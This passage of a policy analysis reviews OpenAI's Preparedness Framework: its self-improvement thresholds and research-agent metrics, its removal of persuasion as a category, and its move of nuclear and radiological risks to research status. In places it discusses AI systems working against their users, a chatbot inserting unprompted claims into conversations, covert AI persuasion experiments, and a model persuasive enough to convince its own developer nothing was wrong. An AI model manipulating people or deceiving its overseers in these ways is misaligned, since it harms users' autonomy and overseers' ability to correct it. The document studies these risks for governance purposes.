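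AI self-improvement capability can be rated High without creating any severe harm. OpenAI says only that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate" and that the company must make large investments in safety, operations and security before its models reach Critical, so in practice High serves as an early warning.

That may be why OpenAI requires only security controls at this level. These controls address one danger, since anyone who stole the model would also gain a faster research programme. They do much less about a model that works against the people using it. It would make sense to require safeguards against misalignment too, as OpenAI does in cybersecurity. AI research is mostly internal work, and loss of control is the harm OpenAI fears. OpenAI does list a report on such safeguards as a "potential response" under one of its Research Categories.

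At the Critical level, OpenAI gives the step from its model o1 to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace. A generation that took 20 weeks in 2024 would take four, one-fifth of the time.

| | 2024 pace | Critical pace |
|---|---|---|
| One generation | 20 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Generations in six months | 1.3 | 6.5 |
| Time for a year of progress at the 2024 pace | 52 weeks | About 10 weeks |

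The 20-week figure is approximate. OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 5 December 2024 and o3 on 16 April 2025, just under 19 weeks later. Counting from the release of the o1 preview in September 2024 to the announcement of o3 that December gives about 14 weeks, and one-fifth of that is less than three weeks. Outsiders would therefore need to know what OpenAI counts as the start and end of a generation to check whether a model had crossed the threshold.

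OpenAI calls the superhuman agent a leading indicator and the faster pace a lagging one. The lagging indicator is easier to observe but comes late. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have gone through about three generations of models before it could confirm the faster pace. It would then have to halt development of a model far more advanced than the one that started the acceleration. It would also have to show that the model caused the faster progress, since more computing power or staff could explain part of it. The leading indicator could come in time, but OpenAI doesn't say what a research agent has to do to count as superhuman.

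### OpenAI's own researchers as the test

In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, covers how agents are used inside the company and their successes and weaknesses. The November figures in this table come from The Rundown AI's account.

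| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success without help on tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success without help on tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Eight-hour agent workdays for each day of a researcher's work | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |
| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |

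The success rates are estimates. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and it counted only tasks whose outcomes it could determine. Researchers also changed which tasks they gave to agents during the year, so some of the improvement may come from people learning what to delegate.

The runtime figures don't show that OpenAI has passed the High threshold, because they don't measure how useful an agent's work is. If a day of an agent's work were worth a day of a good engineer's, each researcher would have had three such assistants by August, and OpenAI would have passed the threshold long ago. But an agent can spend eight hours producing code that nobody uses. Researchers complained to OpenAI about "AI slop" and said that agents had poor research judgement.

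The success rates suggest the opposite, because a strong mid-career engineer would presumably finish far more than 46% of the half-day tasks colleagues handed over. The agents' abilities are also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a finished model. An engineer who failed that often would soon be fired. Still, the threshold concerns total impact rather than reliability, and several cheap agents running continuously might help as much as one dependable colleague.

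A survey in the November report comes closer to what the threshold describes. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. If six people with agents are worth ten without, the agents do the work of four people, or two-thirds of a colleague for each person who remains. The median would have to be 50% for the agents to do the work of one full colleague per remaining person.

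This is a rough calculation from a hypothetical question. Respondents may have imagined having no agents at all rather than the tools of 2024, which would exaggerate the gain. On the other hand, some of the colleagues they would give up are senior researchers, who may be worth more than a mid-career engineer. The result is close enough to the threshold that either conclusion is defensible.

OpenAI's daily work also shows signs that agents have taken over part of an engineer's job. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Yet over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data needed at least one human intervention.

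OpenAI did not connect the September claim to its High threshold. It mentioned the Preparedness Framework in that report only in relation to cybersecurity, and said that research as a whole would probably speed up less than its individual measures suggested. The word "intern" is consistent with a model below High, since an intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer. But OpenAI has a formal threshold for research assistance, and could easily have told readers how the milestone it announced relates to it.

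### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High

OpenAI answered the question about the threshold two months later in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement and the companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, below High. The two models' ratings differ only in this category and are the same in cybersecurity and biology.

In the card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI determines that Astra "meets" the threshold. This finding is firmer than OpenAI's first ratings in biology and cybersecurity, which were precautionary. Mowshowitz praises the company for admitting the result, but doubts that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough if the stakes were highest.

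OpenAI described Astra as the first model at this level that it was deploying externally, which leaves open whether an earlier internal model had met the threshold. OpenAI had already been using Astra inside the company, where a model speeds up OpenAI's research the most. Releasing it externally also gives other developers the same help.

Astra's self-improvement rating added little to what OpenAI had to do, because its High rating in biology already required security controls at the High standard and its Critical rating in cybersecurity required more. OpenAI said it had strengthened its internal protections against "unauthorized, misaligned model behavior", but outsiders can't easily tell how much of this was due to the self-improvement rating.

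### The distance to Critical

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote on 9 September that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He called the existing speed-up "evidence of the direction of travel" and said the company should not pursue full autonomy until it could do so safely. OpenAI's researchers still set priorities and decided which results to pursue, and agents did very little high-level planning.

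METR's estimate for Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much faster development would have to get to reach the Critical level, where a generation takes four weeks. At 1.9 times the old pace, a 20-week generation would take between 10 and 11 weeks. METR's range runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times, and at the top of it a generation would still take about seven weeks. The comparison is loose because METR measured Anthropic against its own history rather than against OpenAI in 2024.

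OpenAI maintains its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale of general progress, and the November report includes it among the outputs of research. The index might help identify Critical self-improvement capability, since a steady rise at five times the 2024 rate would be a sign of it. The GPT-6.2 card has sections on tests for Critical capability in biology and cybersecurity, but for self-improvement it has only a section on tests for High.

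The source of the ideas behind new models may be a better guide to AI self-improvement than speed. OpenAI staff said that people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas the staff discussed, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

OpenAI is deliberately working towards automated research, whereas it is not trying to build a better bioweapons assistant. It aims to have an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028. If that system is better than human scientists, it will meet the leading indicator for Critical, and the halt clause will apply. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement.

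## Persuasion: removed from the framework

Persuasion is the only one of OpenAI's four original categories that version 2 drops completely, without even making it a Research Category.

### What OpenAI tracked in 2023

The 2023 category covered both articles and conversations produced by a model. Strong persuasion, such as a polished podcast or a one-to-one conversation with a campaigner, usually takes a lot of human work, whereas OpenAI worried mainly that a model could produce persuasive content, up to its own level of skill, at almost no cost.

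| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI expected to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade as well as a low-quality article | Very little, because such articles are already common |
| Medium | Persuade as well as a typical op-ed, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Effects like those of hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | Persuade as well as a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
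| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

The category also included tests of deception and of social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compares the model's articles and chatbots with professional writers' articles on political topics. The AI material was no more persuasive overall but did better in three of 12 cases, and OpenAI rated the model's text as marginally Medium. It rated the model's voice Low after a study of more than 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races. Talking to the AI voice changed opinions 65% as much as talking to a person, and a week later the effect was close to zero. GPT-4o was Low in every other category, so persuasion alone raised its overall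 rating to Medium.

OpenAI later used quicker tests. For OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, people graded the models' replies to posts on ChangeMyView, an internet forum where users invite others to change their minds. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles of human replies. OpenAI said clear superhuman performance would be well above the 95th. In another test, people preferred o1's short political messages to those written by GPT-4o 53.3% of the time.

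Some tests involved no people. In one, a model played a con artist and tried to get money from GPT-4o, which played someone who had just been given $100. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that GPT-4.5 received a payment in 57% of games, partly by asking for only two or three dollars. This result is weak evidence about how well the model could manipulate a person.

OpenAI seems to have recognised the problem. In February 2025, it wrote that it was reconsidering its approach because real persuasion also depends on how content is personalised, distributed and repeated over time. According to OpenAI's *Deep research System Card*, for example, the deep research model wrote impressive arguments and received a Medium rating, but it was too slow and used too much computing power for a mass campaign. Two months later, OpenAI removed the category.

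### OpenAI's reasons for removing it

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It also said that it handles them through other policies:

- The Model Spec, OpenAI's guide to how its models should behave, prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views.
- Usage rules prohibit political campaigning and lobbying with its tools.
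- Investigators look for misuse, including influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion.

OpenAI also supports technical standards and state laws that help people see where digital content came from.

The argument about society is a weak reason for removing persuasion. Society also has to prepare for engineered epidemics, and under version 2, OpenAI should contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness while still tracking biology.

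The other policies are useful, but the usage rules and investigations are aimed at customers. A ban on campaigning by customers wouldn't prevent a company from steering what millions of its own users believe. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) illustrates the fear that a company could do this with the example of Grok, a rival company's chatbot, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

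The criteria also don't fully explain the decision, because persuasion could have failed them and still become a Research Category. OpenAI therefore thinks either that persuasion couldn't contribute to severe harm or that its other policies are sufficient, but it doesn't say which.

### Which criterion does persuasion fail?

OpenAI doesn't say which of the five criteria persuasion fails. It mentions its "specific definition of severe harms" when explaining the removal, which suggests that severity was the main problem, but readers have to check persuasion against the other criteria themselves.

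| Criterion | Does persuasion meet it? |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes, although some of the pathways are long |
| Measurable | Arguable: researchers can measure persuasion well, but not how much harm it would do |
| Severe | Election interference clearly fails, but some other scenarios could pass |
| Net new | Probably, because of scale and cost |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Gradual changes of opinion clearly fail, but there are exceptions |

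In the election pathway, a campaign uses AI to talk to millions of voters and changes enough votes for its candidate to win. But OpenAI's definition of severe harm counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so an election won this way does not qualify by itself. The new government would then have to cause a war or an economic collapse, which would depend largely on decisions unrelated to AI.

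Other kinds of manipulation could meet the severity threshold more directly. Suppose that during an epidemic a campaign persuades 3 million people to refuse a vaccine that would have saved one in every 1,000 of them. About 3,000 people would die. One qualifying risk is enough to meet the severity criterion, so the argument that persuasion fails it is strong for elections but arguable for persuasion in general. OpenAI also used the same dollar figure in 2023, when it thought persuasion belonged on the list.

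### What the experiments measure

AI models are now better than expert humans at persuading people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a conversation about something unrelated did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

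AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. AI wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

AI also persuaded people to donate more money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

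These experiments paid people to have a long conversation with a persuader. Velez and colleagues instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

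| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The hidden persuasion had little effect because it rarely happened. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics to discuss, but 40% of the group still never saw basic income mentioned.

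This is reassuring, though less so for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. The one-point change in the hypothetical vote was too small to distinguish from zero. But if it were real and applied to every voter, it would change the margin in a yes-or-no vote by two points, enough to decide a close one. The chatbot's instructions also allowed it to raise the subject at most once in a relevant session. A less cautious operator could push harder, but users would be more likely to notice. The experiment didn't test other methods, such as flooding social media with AI-written posts.

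The two experiments give mixed evidence on whether persuasion meets the "measurable" criterion. Researchers can measure persuasion directly on real people, which they can't do with a biological attack. But the criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. A test of a model's persuasiveness doesn't measure whether people will listen to it, and in these experiments one conversation had ten times the effect of eight weeks of ordinary use.

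That is a reasonable objection to OpenAI's old tests, but OpenAI accepts a similar gap in biology between written test scores and what novices can do in a laboratory. If tests that measure the danger only loosely are good enough for biology, the lack of better tests can't be the only reason to exclude persuasion.

Google DeepMind has shown that testing a model for manipulation is feasible. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes how the company tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model discussed public policy, finance or health with them, sometimes with instructions to use manipulative techniques and sometimes with only a hidden goal. The researchers measured whether people changed their beliefs and whether they would commit money. Google published some of the results in the model's safety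 documents.

Such testing is difficult to automate. In the study, results varied by topic and country, and a model that used manipulative techniques more often wasn't consistently better at changing minds. Counting those techniques in transcripts is therefore a poor substitute for testing people, but recruiting thousands of participants for every release would be slow.

### Is AI persuasion new, and can anyone undo it?

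Politicians and advertisers have always tried to change people's minds, so for AI persuasion to count as a new risk, it has to differ in its scale, its cost or who can do it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that chatbots cost between $48 and $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for traditional campaigns. The paper concludes that chatbots aren't yet a substantially greater threat to democracy than existing methods, because it is hard to get enough people to talk to them. There is a better case that the scale is new, because a campaign could run a million AI conversations but couldn't hire enough champion debaters to talk to a million voters.

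Persuasion may not need frontier AI. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. They found that developers can tune very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as the largest commercial ones, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025).

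Compared with the tools of 2021, a campaign run with one of these small models is still new. But the "net new" criterion also depends on whether the outcome is possible without frontier AI, and a small model from 2025 arguably makes it possible. There is less point in holding back a frontier model if a campaign can do the same with a small one, which is a practical argument for the removal that OpenAI didn't make. The finding came eight months after the decision, so it can't have been the reason.

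The last criterion, that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable, is a clearer obstacle. Opinions usually change gradually, which gives other people time to argue back, and the changes fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the debating experiments, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

There are exceptions. A false rumour could start a bank run within hours, and an election result stands even if voters later change their minds. Persuasion could also prevent its own remedy, because people who believe a false message won't see any need to correct it. A model at the old Critical level could presumably convince both the public and its developer that nothing was wrong.

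Current models seem far from that level. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The effect is large, but 48% is much less than "almost anyone", and agreeing with a policy is easier than acting against one's own interests.

### The critics and the case for removal

Several critics spoke to Fortune the day after OpenAI published version 2. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution and other research organisations, who called the framework an example of the technology sector's "hubris". She argued that persuasion may be existentially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. OpenAI can reply that it designed the framework for harm to thousands of people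 and that it studies its models' effects on emotional well-being separately. This is a fair answer about a single vulnerable user, but it is less convincing for a product with hundreds of millions of users, where small individual risks can add up to thousands of grave injuries.

Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, thought the removal was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. He also wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues", but he offered no evidence about its motive, and the company had already expressed doubts about its tests. The 2026 experiments support his point about persuasive power. They also support the case for removal, because models that were persuasive in paid conversations had little effect in everyday use.

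Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, said it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as their models were "inching up" on them. OpenAI's models had risen to Medium, and the company did not rate o3-mini High partly because it didn't outperform top human writers. A year later, AI was beating champion debaters. This doesn't prove that current models would be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", the standard for High, but under the 2023 rules OpenAI would have had to decide whether they were.

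The best defence of the removal in the article came from a safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously because his employer had not authorised him to comment. He thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service, and said the risk was hard to test before release and more ambiguous than weapons or cyberattacks. Persuasion can also do good. Goldman and Kahn mention research in which chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral, saying that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules.

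The defence is a stronger argument for taking persuasion off the tracked list than for removing it from the framework, because OpenAI could still study an ambiguous, hard-to-test risk as a Research Category.

### Manipulation returns through the law

Thirteen months later, OpenAI included a similar risk in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document addressing Californian and EU rules. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

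The document covers models that meet the legal definitions, which depend partly on the computing power used in training. OpenAI says it won't deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. It also promises to review the document at least once a year and publish material changes within 30 days.

| Risk category | What it covers | Levels of capability |
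|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | Three |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Attacks and accidents involving these weapons or materials | Three, for biological and chemical threats |
| Harmful manipulation | Influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy | None |
| Loss of control | Inability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model | Three, mostly exploratory |

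The document's harm threshold, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, closely follows California's definition of catastrophic risk. Harmful manipulation comes from the EU code, which lists the same four categories. California's definition doesn't include harmful manipulation.

Election interference would rarely kill 50 people in one incident, so it might not meet even this lower bar. It could still count as a systemic risk, because OpenAI says only that systemic risk "includes" such incidents. The EU rules also use a different idea of harm. As Akbulut and colleagues explain, the AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices when they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm", which could be far less than thousands of deaths.

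The legal category has had little visible effect on testing. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks, but calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because of the area's "nascency". It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

There is a good argument for monitoring, because the eight-week experiment suggests that the effect of persuasion depends heavily on how often it reaches people, which a company can observe only once people are using the product. The claim that the area is new is less convincing, since OpenAI had published four levels of persuasion in 2023 and tested thousands of people in 2024, and Google DeepMind had published its own method two months before the document came out.

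A company that writes its own criteria can remove a category, as OpenAI did with persuasion in one paragraph. OpenAI can't drop manipulation from its legal document this way while it follows the EU code. Lawmakers can also protect things that a measure of deaths and economic damage leaves out, such as fair elections. But naming a risk in law doesn't establish how a company should test for it or when it should hold back a model. OpenAI's voluntary 2023 policy had tests, risk levels and a release rule for persuasion, but the document it wrote to satisfy the law in 2026 has none of these specifically for manipulation.

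## Nuclear and radiological weapons: moved to research status

The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 each killed tens of thousands of people, many within a day. Nuclear weapons therefore meet the "severe" and "instantaneous" criteria more clearly than anything on OpenAI's tracked list. In 2023, OpenAI tracked them together with biological and chemical weapons, but in April 2025 it made nuclear and radiological threats a Research Category, with no threshold and no required testing.

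### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI accepts that basic information about weapon design is public, but argues that building a working weapon also takes extensive classified information and expertise. There are also physical barriers, such as obtaining specialised equipment and fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. OpenAI concludes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development "outside a classified context".

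OpenAI doesn't connect these reasons to its criteria, but it is fairly easy to see where each one applies.

| OpenAI's reason | Criterion | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Key knowledge is classified | Measurable | OpenAI can't write or mark questions about steps it isn't allowed to know |
| Material and equipment are hard to get | Plausible, and how much AI adds | A model's advice doesn't supply plutonium |
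| Full study needs a classified setting | Measurable | OpenAI can't check whether its own test scores track the danger |

### Tests without an answer key

OpenAI had already tried to measure this risk with several tests of nuclear and radiological knowledge, which it reported in its December 2024 system card for the model o1. One test had 222 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as enrichment, reactor physics, the theft of radioactive material and weapons design. Another had 87 questions that required expert and tacit knowledge. o1 outperformed the older GPT-4o by 20% on the first test.

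OpenAI used no classified information in these tests. It believed that o1, with its safeguards, could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, but warned that this judgement was limited by what it could test. It wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require the involvement of the US Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories.

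OpenAI could construct tests, but it could not show that they "closely track" the danger, as the criterion requires. A model might know reactor physics well but be no help with the steps that actually stop a bomb maker. OpenAI has a similar problem in biology, but researchers there can run a laboratory trial with novices and a harmless virus. No equivalent trial is possible for nuclear weapons. A company without access to classified information may also be unable to tell a correct answer about a secret step from a confident mistake.

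US law makes the problem worse. Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* explains that under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment someone creates it, even if that person used only public sources. In 1976, Princeton undergraduate John Aristotle Phillips designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information, and the government classified his work. Three years later, a court issued an injunction barring the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The writer had used public sources and interviews, but the government argued that the danger lay in putting the ideas together.

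Zhang and Henderson think courts could treat an AI model's output the same way. Testing a model isn't automatically a crime, because the penalties depend on intent or on having reason to believe the information will be used to injure the United States. But a company can publish less of a test's results as the model's answers become more dangerous.

### How much would AI add?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) supports OpenAI's point about physical barriers. The Forum held workshops in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, and concluded that an attacker's main obstacle is getting high-quality nuclear material rather than hazardous knowledge. If so, even a model that explained bomb design perfectly would leave most attackers without the material. The most sensitive class of material starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium, or 5 kilograms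 of uranium-235 in sufficiently enriched uranium. Facilities protect it with several independent layers of physical and digital security.

This doesn't quite make the risk implausible in OpenAI's sense, since the criterion sets no minimum probability. A model could also help someone overcome the physical barriers. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that AI might piece together scattered public information about a facility, plan a way past its defences, or write convincing messages to deceive its staff. The civilian nuclear industry has long been open about its operations, which was less risky when people had to request documents and read them by hand. The Forum describes these possibilities as preliminary and thinks AI is more likely to accelerate existing threats than to create entirely new ones.

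The physical argument is also weaker for governments than for terrorists. A state with its own enrichment plant can produce fissile material, so engineering advice might save it a lot of time. OpenAI's definition seems to cover this case, because it includes a model that could "significantly accelerate" the development of a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". That sounds more like a secret state programme than a terrorist cell, but most of the barriers OpenAI lists are ones that would stop terrorists.

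### A dirty bomb is a different problem

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The best-known type, the dirty bomb, combines conventional explosives with radioactive material (Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing*, 2025). OpenAI calls the risks of nuclear and radiological weapons "related but distinct", but gives the same reasons for moving both to research status.

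| OpenAI's reason | Nuclear weapon | Dirty bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Key knowledge is classified | Applies strongly | Applies weakly, because the basic principle is public |
| Material is hard to get | Applies strongly to a group without state support | Applies less, because hospitals and industry use radioactive sources |
| Specialised equipment is necessary | Applies | Applies much less, because conventional explosives are enough |
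| Full study needs a classified setting | Applies | Applies partly, for instance to the security of particular sites |

Thieves have taken radioactive material without help from AI. In 1987, two men removed a radiotherapy source from an abandoned clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, apparently without knowing what it was. The caesium inside contaminated about 250 people and killed four.

OpenAI's reasons therefore explain the nuclear decision much better than the radiological one. A stronger argument for not tracking dirty bombs is that they probably fail the severity criterion. A dirty bomb could spread panic and make part of a city unusable, but would be unlikely to cause casualties or losses on the scale OpenAI requires. OpenAI makes a similar point when it says nuclear risks are likely to be "of substantially greater severity", but it uses this to decide which research to do first.

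Sabotage of a nuclear facility is harder to categorize. Experts at the Forum's workshops considered it one of the two most severe outcomes, along with the theft of material for a bomb, because it could cause a massive release of radiation. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima nuclear accident would cost 21.5 trillion yen, then a little under $200 billion, so a deliberate disaster of that kind could roughly meet OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. An attacker wouldn't need to know how to build a weapon. OpenAI's cybersecurity category might cover a model that could hack the plant's control systems, but not one that mainly helped with a physical attack.

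### What OpenAI still does

OpenAI trains its models not to help with high-risk questions about building weapons, and it evaluates how well they follow this policy. These evaluations measure whether a model refuses, not what it could do if someone got past the refusal. For this reason, OpenAI tries to remove refusals from its capability tests in the Tracked Categories.

OpenAI gives nuclear weapons priority over radiological ones in its research, and it promises to consult US national security bodies about how to assess the risks. If a model showed a dangerous nuclear capability, OpenAI's listed response is to strengthen safeguards and consider further action with the US government. But it has not set a capability level that would trigger this response.

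OpenAI's contacts with the government have grown since then, though much of the work is about using AI rather than testing its dangers. In August 2025, the Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025) announced that OpenAI's reasoning models were running on a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Researchers from the other two US nuclear weapons laboratories share the machine, according to Los Alamos. OpenAI also has an agreement with the Department of Energy on information sharing and coordination.

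These arrangements slightly weaken the argument from classification. OpenAI still can't study nuclear weapons in its own offices, but people with the necessary clearance and knowledge already have its models on a classified network. OpenAI would need those people to assess how much the models could help someone build a bomb.

### All four weapon types return in the legal document

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks back into a single category, which ranges from designing a weapon to acquiring and using one. But OpenAI repeats its argument about classified knowledge and physical barriers almost word for word, and writes that it "principally" builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats.

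Tier 1, the category's lowest capability level, covers models that offer little more than public information or give experts minor help. Tiers 2 and 3 reuse the Preparedness Framework's biological and chemical thresholds. A model that gave a state's engineers major help with a nuclear weapon, but was poor at biology and chemistry, would be too capable for Tier 1 but would not meet the definition of Tier 2 or 3.

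OpenAI presumably based its severity and probability estimates on much less evidence for nuclear weapons than for biological ones. The lower legal harm threshold matters most for dirty bombs, since contamination could cost more than $1 billion while causing far less damage than version 2 requires. Even so, the document has no separate tier for radiological weapons.

### What testing with the government has shown

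In October 2024, the White House told the Department of Energy to seek, within 120 days, a way to test AI models rapidly for nuclear and radiological risks, including with classified data. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the department's NNSA had been testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024, and that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

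After a year of this testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level it could share with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations, which it announced in August 2025. To test the classifier without exposing state secrets or users' data, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts and the NNSA checked the labels.

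The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Those figures imply that roughly 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were 400 prompts in total, only about 108 were harmless, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 3%. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, but a second system recognised them as harmless.

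This is good evidence that a government can help a company build a safeguard without revealing government secrets. It is much weaker evidence that the measurement problem can be solved in public, because the published figures measure how well the classifier sorts conversations, not how much Claude could help a weapons programme. The NNSA may have a good idea of how much it could help, but outsiders can't learn that from these figures.

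Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a more basic objection. She calls Anthropic's promise "security theater" and argues that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. She is right that a model can't repeat documents that weren't in its training data. But Phillips had no access to secrets either, and a model that reasons well might combine public information as he did. A paper design is a long way from a working weapon, so his example shows only that keeping secrets out of the training data isn't a complete safeguard.

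### Should the gravest risk go untracked?

The obvious objection to OpenAI's decision is that a nuclear explosion is among the worst things its product could contribute to, so the company should keep tracking the risk even though secrecy makes nuclear capability hard to measure.

One argument for moving the category to research status is that a threshold without a valid test gives false assurance. If OpenAI kept the category and rated each model with multiple-choice questions, a rating below High would look like evidence that the model was safe, even though the questions might have missed the important steps. It is more honest for the company to admit that it doesn't know whether the model is safe.

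That is a good reason not to publish a misleading rating, but it doesn't justify the lack of a threshold very well. OpenAI could define a dangerous level of nuclear capability and state that it has no reliable way to test for it. It could also take precautions when it can't rule out that a model has reached that level, as it has done in other categories. The precautions needn't be burdensome, since Anthropic reports that nuclear conversations are rare, and its classifier works without a public measure of what the model can do.

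OpenAI's better defence is that AI may not add much while the material is so hard to get. Anthropic's choices lend this some support. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists criteria for choosing priority threats, including likely damage, a clear role for AI and comparison with historical cases. Measurability isn't one of the criteria, yet nuclear weapons still aren't a priority threat. In 2025, Anthropic's policy had a threshold covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the weapons thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover only chemical and biological ones. So nuclear weapons might have stayed off OpenAI's list even without the "measurable" criterion. But if OpenAI thinks the physical barriers are decisive, better tests would make little difference, and it should give those barriers as its reason.

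Some tests don't need classified data. The Forum proposes evaluating whether models can help people steal nuclear material or sabotage a facility, which are problems of physical and digital security rather than weapon design. For weapon design, OpenAI could adopt a government's classified test and publish only whether a model had crossed the threshold. The US government is already building classified benchmarks for cybersecurity under an executive order of June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises that process because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It recommends using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. A classified nuclear test would also need independent assessment, since the public would see only the result.

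## Autonomy, replication, sandbagging and undermining safeguards: held as research topics

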